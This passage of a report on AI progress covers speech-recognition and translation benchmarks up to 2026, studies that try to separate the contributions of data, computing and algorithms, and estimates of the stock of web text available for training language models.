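| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.2 | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.4 | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| Meta Omnilingual ASR 7B v2 | 8.1 | 4.4 | – |

Cohere's model led on short English clips, and ElevenLabs's led on the other two tests. The top models on short clips scored so closely that their order may well have changed since. Omnilingual ASR, which covers by far the most languages, ranked only 53rd in English. NVIDIA's models also lost some English accuracy when the company added languages.

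Text without audio is still important, since six of the eight systems in the English top ten whose design is public use a large language model to produce their transcripts. Whisper's web data also still influences other systems, since about a third of the open models reuse its speech network or its design.

The leaders' training data is harder to identify. The ranking gives no design for the closed commercial systems, and Chen and colleagues note that the training data for Whisper and NVIDIA's Canary is undisclosed. The groups that did give details treated machine-made transcripts differently. OpenAI tried to remove them from Whisper's original collection, while they made up more than half of the hours on which Google fine-tuned its 2023 model. Srivastav and colleagues can't rule out that some systems trained on the test recordings. They use several tests partly so that a suspiciously good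 score on one stands out.

Error rates are much higher for some languages and kinds of speech than the low averages for English. Even after Google added machine-made transcripts in each language, its 2023 model got 23% of the words wrong in Hausa, 31% in Yoruba and 35% in Pashto. Whisper's error rate in 2022 was 36% for meetings recorded with a distant microphone, compared with 17% when each speaker wore a microphone. Larger OWLS models were better at transcribing speakers who switch between English and Portuguese, but not those who switch between English and Chinese.

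Some languages have no agreed written form for a recognizer to transcribe speech into. Keren and colleagues included only languages with an established writing system, and one reference database lacks sufficient information about the scripts of 2,586 languages.

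## Translation by general-purpose language models, 2020 to 2026

The large language models that now produce the transcripts in many speech recognizers can also translate. Developers train them mostly on plain text, to predict the next word. OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate in 2020, although OpenAI had not set out to train it for that. If plain text is enough, developers no longer need parallel text, and the 2012 claim's emphasis on translated words is out of date.

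### Translation by prompt

A user gets a translation by writing a prompt, a piece of text that the model continues. A simple prompt has "French:" and a French sentence on one line, and "English:" on the next. On web pages laid out like this, the next words are usually a translation, so the model gives a translation a high probability. Like a neural translator trained on parallel text, it calculates the probability of each next word given the source sentence and the translation so far. The prompt can also begin with a few example sentences and their translations, which show the task and language the user wants without changing the model's parameters.

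In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) tested several prompts for translating from English into 44 languages with PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with chrF, which resembles BLEU but counts shared sequences of characters. When the prompt named the languages in English, the average score was 31.1, and only 69% of the output was in the right language. Writing each language's name in that language, such as "Français" instead of "French", raised the score to 45.0 and the share in the right language to 97%. With five example translations in the prompt, the score was 50.3 whichever names they used. Much of PaLM's apparent weakness in these languages therefore came from the wording of the prompt.

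### Translations in the training data by accident

Google had not deliberately included a collection of parallel text in PaLM's training data, but people publish translations all over the web. Briakou and colleagues searched for translations in that data, which held 780 billion words and word pieces. They split long documents into fragments and used one program to label the language of every word. They then picked out the documents and fragments that mixed English with another language. A second program turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and was designed to produce similar lists for sentences with the same meaning in any language. If two sentences in the same document or fragment had similar enough lists, the group counted them as a translation.

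Only 1.4% of the fragments were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. The collection was so large that it still held more than 30 million sentence pairs. Of these, 3.3 million were in French and English, 50% more than IBM used to train Candide. The pairs were also good enough that a neural translator trained from scratch on the French–English ones had a BLEU score of 37.3, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from WMT's public data.

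To find out how much the accidental translations mattered, the group trained smaller models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They removed one kind of text after another and replaced it with other text to keep the total the same. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, without examples in the prompt.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
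|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Text containing translations made up about 0.5% of the training material. Removing it lowered the smaller model's score by 59%, but the larger model's by only 8%. With five examples in the prompt, the larger model's score fell by 10%, from 30.4 to 27.4. A larger network can apparently learn more about translation from text that contains no translations, so computing power replaced some of the parallel text.

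The experiment probably understates the value of translations, because the filters missed some, including any shorter than a sentence. The "English only" collection also contained some non-English text, which helps explain the surprising 17.3 in the last row. After training on that collection, the larger model could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. Nobody retrained PaLM itself, which had 67 times as many parameters as the larger test model, so the effect at full size is unknown.

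Plain text did not make up for a lack of translations in the 29 languages with the least text, where the larger model scored only 2.6 even with all the training text included. These languages also had the fewest accidental translations. Across all 44 languages, the correlation between the amount of plain text and the number of fragments with translations was 0.94. A model's better performance in French than in Lao is therefore weak evidence about which of the two kinds of text matters.

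### Combining plain and parallel text

Developers can also fine-tune a language model on a set of translations, so that the user no longer needs examples in the prompt. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how the benefit of plain text depends on the size of that set. They trained a network with 3 billion parameters on web text in English and one other language, and fine-tuned it at several stages on translations from English into German, French or Romanian. In most cases the BLEU score followed

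BLEU = (log(A × D^α))^β

where D is the amount of web text, and A, α and β depend on the languages and the set of translations. The part in brackets equals log A + α log D. If β is 1, each doubling of the web text therefore adds the same number of points, as each doubling of the parallel text did for phrase-based systems.

More web text helped most when there were few translations. With the full WMT collections, which ranged from 312 million word pieces for Romanian to 21 billion for French, extra web text made almost no difference, and a network trained on the translations alone did about as well. Koehn and Knowles had found a weaker form of this pattern with phrase-based systems.

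The language of the plain text also mattered. For translation into German and French, web text in the target language alone was nearly as good as an even mixture with English, while English alone was clearly worse. Isik and colleagues suggest that this is because the network has to write German or French. With English-only web text and a small set of French translations, more pretraining eventually lowered the BLEU score, even as the network got better at predicting the words of the human translations.

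### The WMT evaluation of 2025

By 2024, general-purpose models were winning the annual WMT evaluation. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the winners in nine language pairs. Tower, a language model that the company Unbabel had trained further for translation, was among the winners in eight.

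The next year's test was harder because the organizers used a program to pick texts that were likely to be hard to translate. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human judgements for 16 language pairs. For most pairs, the judges marked each error as minor or major and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first or tied for first among the machines in 14 pairs, all except English to Chinese and English to Egyptian Arabic.

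The table shows nine of the pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation system built on Tencent's Hunyuan, was the best entry in the class for smaller open models.

| From English into | Human translation | Best machine | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini) | 63.2 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini) | 70.3 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini) | 79.9 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini) | 87.1 |
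| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini) | 80.2 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) | 88.2 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 (Gemini) | 1.7 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 3.2 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini) | 4.8 |

Human translations were in the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that included them. WMT pays professional translators, but their work doesn't get the checks that a published book or a sworn translation gets, so the machine translations were being compared with ordinary professional work.

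Specialized systems did well in languages with plenty of text. Algharb, another participant's system, won in Chinese, and Shy-hunyuan-MT shared first place in Italian and Korean. In other languages, specialized systems often trailed. NLLB, which Meta had trained specifically to translate some 200 languages, scored 24.1 in Icelandic. In 1993, SYSTRAN's translations, produced with hand-written rules, had conveyed more of the meaning than Candide's. SYSTRAN had long since moved to neural networks, and its Japanese entry scored 75.6, ten points below Gemini.

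Google and OpenAI don't publish their training data, so these results can't show how much parallel text the winners used. The companies may well have added translations deliberately. Gemini also ran in "thinking" mode, which does extra computation before answering, and Kocmi and colleagues could not tell how much that contributed.

### The WMT evaluation of 2026

The 2026 evaluation covered 23 language pairs and closed to entries in early July, so it left out later models. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the human scores for 16 of the pairs. The six strongest machine entries in its results were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and four systems from research teams (TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen and UvA-MT). Their average scores on the same passages differed by only about three points out of 100.

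Some of these teams improved their translations by using more computation rather than more text. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to write and refine a series of candidate translations for each passage. Language models then compared the candidates in pairs and voted for the best.

Translators working from scratch had the highest average, although they covered only six of the 16 pairs. People who corrected machine output came eighth if every passage counts equally and second if every document does. The two averages differ because a spoken document was a single passage, while a software document could have up to 37. Another paper from the autumn, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), reports that machines now surpass the human reference on accuracy, but also that the systems'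 ranking changes with the method of judging. Claims that machines have overtaken translators depend heavily on how the judges score the work.

The smaller open models, several of them built for translation, were well behind. Kanojia and colleagues had entered a mix of translations from several models, choosing one for each document mainly by automatic scores. Their translations were about level with the six leaders where they had chosen GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but 14 to 17 points behind all six on the same passages where they had chosen an open model. The comparison is slightly unfair to the open models, because the group may have picked translations whose automatic scores were too high.

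A gain on an automatic score is now poor evidence that one good translation system is better than another, because such scores have disagreed with human ratings. MetricX, one of the best-known scorers, is a neural network trained to predict those ratings. It ranked Google's open TranslateGemma first of seven families of models, but when people rated documents taken from each family, TranslateGemma came second from last. In 2025, automatic scores put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every language pair but one. People ranked it lower, possibly because its developers had used such scores as a reward in training. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a scorer that ranked from-scratch human translations in the middle of the field, although people ranked them first.

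### How quality varies with the amount of text

The strongest models of 2026 translate well into many languages that have only a moderate amount of text available. Based on the figures in *In the Blind*, the six leading models averaged roughly 82 out of 100 for Armenian, Kazakh and Icelandic, about the same as for Russian. They averaged 80 for Estonian, 77 for Belarusian and 88 for Japanese. They averaged only 69 for German, on 68 documents, which suggests that such differences are not a reliable guide to how well the models translate each language. Each language had its own judges and mixture of texts.

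Smaller models depend much more on the language. On MetricX, where 0 is perfect and 25 is worst, GPT-5.5 had an error of 3.3 for German and 5.3 for Armenian. The open model Aya, with 32 billion parameters, had 3.1 for German and 19.0 for Armenian. (People agreed with MetricX that Aya was weaker overall.)

When asked to translate into a language with little text, a model often writes in a neighbouring language that has more. In 2025, systems produced Swahili instead of Maasai, Hindi instead of Marathi, and Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. In 2026, the European model EuroLLM was told to translate a film dialogue into Kazakh but produced fluent Russian. Kanojia and colleagues used three automatic scores, and all three were higher for the Russian translation than for any Kazakh version.

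A close relative with more text can also help a language. Bhojpuri, from northern India, has far less text than Hindi but shares its script and much of its vocabulary, and judges in 2025 rated Gemini's translations above the human ones. For Maasai, which has no such relative, Kocmi and colleagues called the machine translations largely unusable. But the human translation also scored below 10 and the judges hardly agreed with one another, so the results are weak evidence of which system was best.

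Thousands of other languages have never appeared in WMT's tests. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (November 2026) states that even the leading models cannot translate languages such as Owens Valley Paiute, from California, without help, and that enough text in such languages is unlikely ever to appear.

### One grammar book for Kalamang

Many of these languages have a grammar book, written by a linguist who spent years with the speakers. Kalamang, from western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models a prompt containing material from a Kalamang grammar of about 500 pages, entries from a word list and some translated sentences. The models of the time could not process the whole book at once.

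| chrF score | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Person who learned from the same materials | 51.6 | 57.0 |

*Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* reported that the models scored near zero when translating Kalamang without any reference materials. In February 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in an entire grammar book of the language, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

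A grammar book gives a language model both hand-written rules and example sentences with translations, which are paired data. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested the explanations and the examples separately. Almost all of the improvement in translation came from the example sentences, and there was no evidence that the models could make effective use of the explanations when translating. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which have more text. A conventional translation network fine-tuned on the book's parallel sentences did about as well as a language model given the whole book.

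This is the most direct comparison of written rules with paired data in the history of machine translation, and it clearly favours paired data. But it tests only how well a language model can work out from a linguist's prose what to do with a particular sentence, whereas a system like SYSTRAN applied every rule exactly as its author intended. The person who learned Kalamang from the book did better than the models of 2023, so the book's explanations may contain useful information that those models could not use.

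It is unclear whether the models of 2026 can use a written grammar. *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (September 2026), in its review of earlier work, still describes their understanding of grammars as possibly limited. Researchers have meanwhile tried to train the skill directly. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) uses a Kalamang prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning about the language. The prompt supplies the closest dictionary entry for each word and a translated sentence with similar words, so most of the help is again paired data. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) has models reason through grammatical information because, in languages with extremely little text, they still struggle to convey the basic meaning of a sentence.

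Hand-written rules are still used where parallel text is scarce. The 2026 evaluation included Ladin and Ligurian, two small languages of Italy, and Northern Sámi, spoken in the far north of Scandinavia. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a system called Grammatist that supplies a language model with explicit linguistic knowledge. It also lists Flammie Pirinen's entry for Northern Sámi, built with the rule-based system Apertium from existing dictionaries and translation rules.

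## Attempts to separate data, hardware and algorithms

The experiments with grammar books changed one input at a time. Broader analyses of what has driven progress in AI are much less controlled. Some compare the dates of inventions and others fit curves to published results, and their conclusions differ on which input mattered most.

### Six milestones and their dates

In 2016 the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross argued for the importance of data in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short essay for Edge. For each of six celebrated advances, he gave the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset at the time.

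| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognizes objects in photographs | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |
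| Average | | 18.2 | 2.7 |

In his 2016 essay "Datasets Over Algorithms", Alexander Wissner-Gross compared the dates of AI breakthroughs with the dates of the algorithms and datasets behind them. He reported that the breakthroughs came on average about eighteen years after the algorithms were proposed, but less than three years after the datasets became available. Averages calculated from his dates match these figures. He inferred that datasets may have been the limiting factor, and that the algorithms for future breakthroughs may already be in the literature and lack only the right data.

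Wissner-Gross describes his cases as the "most publicized" advances of thirty years and gives no other rule for choosing them. A list of successes leaves out datasets that existed for years before anyone made a breakthrough with them, such as Switchboard. Its recordings were about 19 years old in 2011, when deep networks cut the error on telephone speech by a third. Adding that case would raise the average age of the datasets from 2.7 to 5.0 years. This is still far below the figure for algorithms, but it shows how much an average of six cases can depend on which ones are chosen.

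He also dates algorithms and datasets by different rules. In five of the six entries, the algorithm is "a variant of" an older one, and he uses the older one's date. For Watson's dataset, which included Wikipedia, he counts from an update the year before, although Wikipedia was already ten years old. He dates the algorithm in Google's translation system to 1988, although the system's phrase tables and tuning for BLEU were much newer.

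In at least two cases the dataset was also the test. GoogLeNet trained on part of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and its near-human result was on the same collection. Nobody could have reached human level on ImageNet before it existed. The Atari games were hardly a dataset, since the program produced its own examples by playing them. The short lags in these cases partly measure how fast researchers solve a test once it exists.

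The table has no column for hardware. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) traces the turning point in image recognition to graphics processors, which first sped up deep learning by 5 to 15 times in about 2009. That was five years before GoogLeNet, so the hardware was about as new as ImageNet and, by Wissner-Gross's reasoning, was also a limiting factor. But almost any hardware would pass his test, because researchers replace their computers every few years whether or not computing power limits their progress.

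The speech entry dates human-level recognition of spontaneous speech to 1994 and attributes it to recordings of *Wall Street Journal* articles, which doesn't fit the record. The recordings were of people reading the articles aloud, and the error rate on real telephone conversations was still 43% in 1995. In 2014, Huang and colleagues hoped that recognizers would match human listeners within the next forty years. If the milestone is instead Microsoft's 2016 claim of human parity, and the key dataset is the 2004 Fisher collection, the dataset was 12 years old at the time of the milestone, not 3.

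The translation entry is better, since Google did win with a lot of new text. But the 1.8 trillion words and symbols he mentions are closer to the collection Google described in 2007 than to the one Och described in 2005. More importantly, the new text was plain text, and Och had found that doubling plain text helped much less than doubling parallel text. Google also beat teams that had the same parallel text, so its lead did not come from the kind of data that the 2012 claim emphasizes.

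### The case for computing power

Wissner-Gross links Deep Blue's victory to a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, while Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, attributes it to massive search on special hardware. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of planning as if they will always have today's computers. If that were true, the best way to improve a program would be to build in what they know about chess or speech. He says this works for a while, but within a few years computing gets so much cheaper that a general method that can use any amount of it overtakes programs built on expert knowledge.

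Speech recognition is one of Sutton's main examples. He describes the ARPA project of the 1970s as a contest in which statistical methods that did much more computation beat methods based on human knowledge. Statistical methods did win eventually, but Harpy, which met ARPA's targets in 1976, was not purely statistical. In discussing deep learning, Sutton credits "learning on huge training sets" as well as computation, so his main contrast is between learning and built-in knowledge. He agrees with Muehlhauser and Salamon about hand-written rules and disagrees with them about hardware, but he offers no measurements that separate the effects of hardware from those of data.

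According to the history by Huang and colleagues, the fastest computer available for routine speech research in 1976 had 4 megabytes of memory, enough only for tasks in which few words could come next. By 2014 researchers could train with a million times as much computing power. Huang and colleagues think the basic algorithms for learning and search did not change substantially over the same period. James Baker, one of Huang's two coauthors, spent 15 years developing the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking. Its advantage was simpler algorithms that ran in real time on an ordinary desktop computer, rather than a lower error rate.

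Yet they conclude that the power of modern systems comes mainly from the ability to "collect, process, and learn from very large datasets", which needs both data and hardware. They also plot error against hours of training speech, with one curve for Gaussian mixtures and a lower one for deep networks. They call the chart illustrative because it combines results from many papers. It shows that more data and the change of method both lower the error, but it doesn't show how much computing either method required.

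Thompson and colleagues tried to measure the effect of computing power directly. They argue on theoretical grounds that the computing power needed is closely tied to the amount of data. Error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times the data. If the network must grow in proportion to the data, it also becomes four times larger. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the size of the network times the number of examples, so it rises sixteenfold.

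A simulation also bears on the old dispute about hand-written rules. Models had to predict a quantity that depended on 10 of 1,000 possible factors. A model that knew the right ten needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy. A model that considered all 1,000 needed 1,500, or 175 with a technique that favours simple explanations. An "expert" model, with nine of the right factors and one wrong one, did better at first than the models that considered all 1,000, but then stopped improving. This resembles the history of translation, in which SYSTRAN's rules did well while parallel text was scarce.

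For their measurements, Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 papers and estimated the computing used from the number of processors, their speed and the training time. For English–French translation they found roughly

error ∝ compute^(−1/50)

so ten times the computing power cuts the error by only about 4.5%. The "error" here appears to be 100 minus the BLEU score, which makes it a poor scale for extrapolation. They project that an error of 30% would take about 100 billion times the computing of the best system. That would be a BLEU score of 70, and Och had put even human translators at about 63 on Arabic news.

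Systems that used more computing were usually also newer and often trained on more text, so the curve can't isolate the effect of hardware. The larger Transformer scored higher than Google's earlier network on this test using a sixth of the computation. For image recognition, the group tried to account for better methods by adding a time trend. The effect of computing power remained as strong, and three years of better methods improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in computing. The group couldn't estimate this for speech recognition because too few papers on Switchboard reported how much computing was used.

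A related study, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), attributes half or more of the improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. That share implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power.

### Why the shares don't add up

A formula from 2022 for the loss of language models helps to explain why such estimates conflict. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, take it as their starting point:

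loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is a minimum that remains however large N and D become. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the amount of text grows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both exponents are 0.3, so multiplying either input by ten halves its term. A small model starts with a model term of 1.6 and a data term of 0.4. The table gives the loss above the floor.

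| | Original text | Ten times the text | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 | 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 | 10% |
| Model 1,000 times larger | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 33% |

The extra text reduces the loss by 0.2 in both rows, which is a tenth of the avoidable loss with the small model and a third with the large one. The credit that data gets therefore depends on whether the text or the model grew first. If each input gets credit for the share it removes when it is added last, the text gets 33% and the larger model 78% (from 1.8 to 0.4), which adds up to more than 100%.

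The contribution of data is harder to isolate because training on more data also takes more computation. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so training the same model on ten times the text takes ten times the computation. Researchers may therefore credit the same reduction in error to data or to hardware, depending on which they plot it against. Both plots can be accurate, but adding the two shares counts the same gain twice.

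In translation, a small network can limit the value of data even more. The formula of Bansal and colleagues predicts that going from 16 million to 512 million sentence pairs would cut the loss by 18% for their Transformer with 300 million parameters, and by 63% for a network so large that its size no longer matters.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, can give shares that add up to the total by averaging each factor's contribution over all possible orders in which the factors could be added. The method treats every order as equally likely, which is an accounting convention rather than a historical fact.

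### Algorithmic progress in language models

Ho and colleagues applied this method to language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted the formula to the results of 231 models on Wikipedia articles or newspaper text, including some they had tested themselves. They let the effective size of the model and of its training text grow with the date. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over the nine years to 2023, this amounts to a 22,000-fold reduction in the computing needed, while the computing actually used grew about a millionfold.

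The paper attributes 49% of the improvement from a recurrent network of 2012 to OpenAI's GPT-3 to larger models, 32% to more text and 19% to greater efficiency. For the step from a recurrent network of 2016 to a Transformer of 2018, it attributes 79% to larger models and none to more text. It summarizes such results by saying that 60 to 95% of the gains came from scaling up computing, but this share includes the gains from more text, so it is not evidence that hardware mattered more than data.

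Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small models with and without the main improvements of the period and found that most improvements cut the computing needed by less than half. The gains also overlapped, so together the improvements reduced computing by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 given by multiplying their separate gains.

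The Transformer was the exception because its advantage over the LSTM, the previous standard recurrent network, grew with scale. The modern Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest loss and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Extrapolating both trends to 2023 computing budgets gives an estimated 352-fold gain in efficiency from the switch to Transformers. The other main "algorithmic" advance, a 3.7-fold gain, consisted of giving models more data. As training budgets grew, developers had been advised to enlarge models faster than their training text, but research in 2022 showed that both should grow at the same rate.

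Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total factor of 3,360, of which these two changes make up 88% on a logarithmic scale. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on extending the LSTM's curve to compute budgets about 100,000 times larger than those in the experiments. The finding that the Transformer's curve is steeper seems more reliable, and the paper cites an earlier study that found the same for the acoustic models in speech recognizers. This finding differs from the results of Hestness and of Bansal, in which better designs left the slope almost unchanged, though neither compared a Transformer with a fully recurrent network on translation.

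If an algorithm's value grows with scale, hardware and algorithms can't have separate shares of the credit. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, gives an example using somewhat higher estimates than those in the current version of the paper by Gundlach's group. From 2017 to 2025, algorithms improved efficiency by a factor of 21,400 at the budgets developers actually had, but the factor would have been 155 if budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Forethought adds that Gundlach's group may have underrated mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each word. The group's paper gives these models a constant factor of 2, but two other studies found factors of 7 and 20 that were still growing with scale.

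Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. According to Gundlach and colleagues, if developers added nothing new after mixture-of-experts and simply trained larger models each year, efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

Anson Ho has since become sceptical of his own estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he collects estimates of software progress that range, including their margins of error, from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess is about 10 times a year, including post-training. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ a millionfold in efficiency, although their designs are fairly similar. He thinks better data explains much of the gap.

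His 2024 study had also assumed that all developers had equally good methods and data at any date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates what individual companies do better from what the whole field has learned. Among the smallest models to reach a fixed benchmark score, the training computation fell about fiftyfold between a Google model and a later one from Nvidia, and the two kinds of progress contributed about equally to the fall. A company's private training data would presumably count as part of what that company does better.

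### Better data counted as better algorithms

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge objects to calling all progress that computing doesn't explain "algorithmic". He compares Llama 2 with the later Qwen3, two open language models with almost the same design. Qwen3 is far better, and he attributes nearly all of the difference to a larger set of training data that is much closer to the tasks people test. Some of this is paired data, consisting of questions with example answers that companies pay doctors and scientists to write. He admits that he has no detailed evidence, and proposes an experiment that would train old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of computing.

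In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations for each. They couldn't compare losses fairly because the training texts differed, so they compared scores on ten relatively easy sets of questions. The newer text reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

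This is the most direct support for Millidge's view, and it is also a fixed-data comparison, since each design was paired with each collection. The factors multiply to 44, but the 2025 design with the 2025 text was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, going by the yearly rate that Patel and Han report. They found that the two kinds of gain were mostly independent when measured in test scores, but the gains evidently aren't independent when measured in computing.

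Most of the newer collections select pages from the same crawl of the web. The latest, UltraFineWeb, uses a program trained to predict which pages will improve a model. Part of the gain attributed to data therefore comes from a better algorithm for choosing text. The size of the gain also depends on the test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than an older set of web pages, probably because the test questions resembled ordinary web prose.

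The balance may be different for large models. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit unusually from careful data selection because their capacity is limited. They also think better designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't detect. Similarly, according to Forethought's summary, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) concludes that filtering helps when computing power is scarce, but that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all.

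OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later a small model called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) offers a guess at how the whole 600-fold saving breaks down: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient code and 8 from better text. On a logarithmic scale, text would then account for about a third of the saving, hardware for a little less, and algorithms and code together for about 40%. The author calls himself far from an expert and didn't check the numbers in detail. The factor for text would probably also be smaller on a test of predicting ordinary web pages, because nanochat learned from educational material and GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to.

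## Where future AI systems can get training data

Better text may explain a good part of the recent progress in language models, and where more of it can come from depends on the task. People have published so many translations between French and English that Google collected millions of sentence pairs by accident. Transcripts of casual telephone calls are rare, but DARPA could pay typists to make them. A computer can produce its own examples of proofs, because a proof checker such as Lean can accept or reject each attempt with very little computation. Owens Valley Paiute has little text to collect and few speakers to hire, and no program can check whether a translation is right.

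### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2022; revised June 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how much text people have published. The estimate is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One token is about 0.8 English words.

The revised estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

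250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Every number in this sum is uncertain, especially the first. Allowing for this, the group's median estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of the web is spam or repetition, so the group assumes developers can use only 10 to 40% of it without harming the model. They then adjust upwards because a model can be trained on the same text several times. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

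The 2022 edition put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that models would use all of it by 2024. The estimate grew about thirtyfold in two years because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text during training does little harm. The stock of usable data therefore depends partly on how researchers filter and reuse text.

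Villalobos and colleagues forecast when the text will run out by combining the past growth of training sets, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year, with a projection of computing power. Their median date for a model trained on the entire stock is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than would be efficient, because it is cheaper to run. If they do this moderately, the median date moves to 2027.

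The training sets that developers had disclosed by late 2026 are much smaller than the stock. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of two Chinese models, about a ninth of the stock. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports 22 trillion, but other models generated about 10 trillion of those. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, but Motif's tokens can span several words, so the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens in other models.

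The largest training sets of early 2024 typically had around 10 trillion tokens. Growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, they would have reached about 58 trillion by 2026, so these disclosed sets are behind the trend. If growth returned to that pace, sets starting at 33 trillion tokens would still use up the stock in two and a half years.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases of downloadable models. Developers gave the size of the training set for 37 of them, but an adequate breakdown by subject for only three and by language for only two. The audit did not cover closed models, which may be using more data.

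Private text could add to the supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and they doubt that anyone can, because it would violate users' privacy, invite lawsuits and require rival companies to pool their data. Developers can also license data. DeepSeek says it trains on licensed data as well as public web pages, but The Decoder points out that DeepSeek's technical report names no datasets or licensors.

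### Reading the same text again

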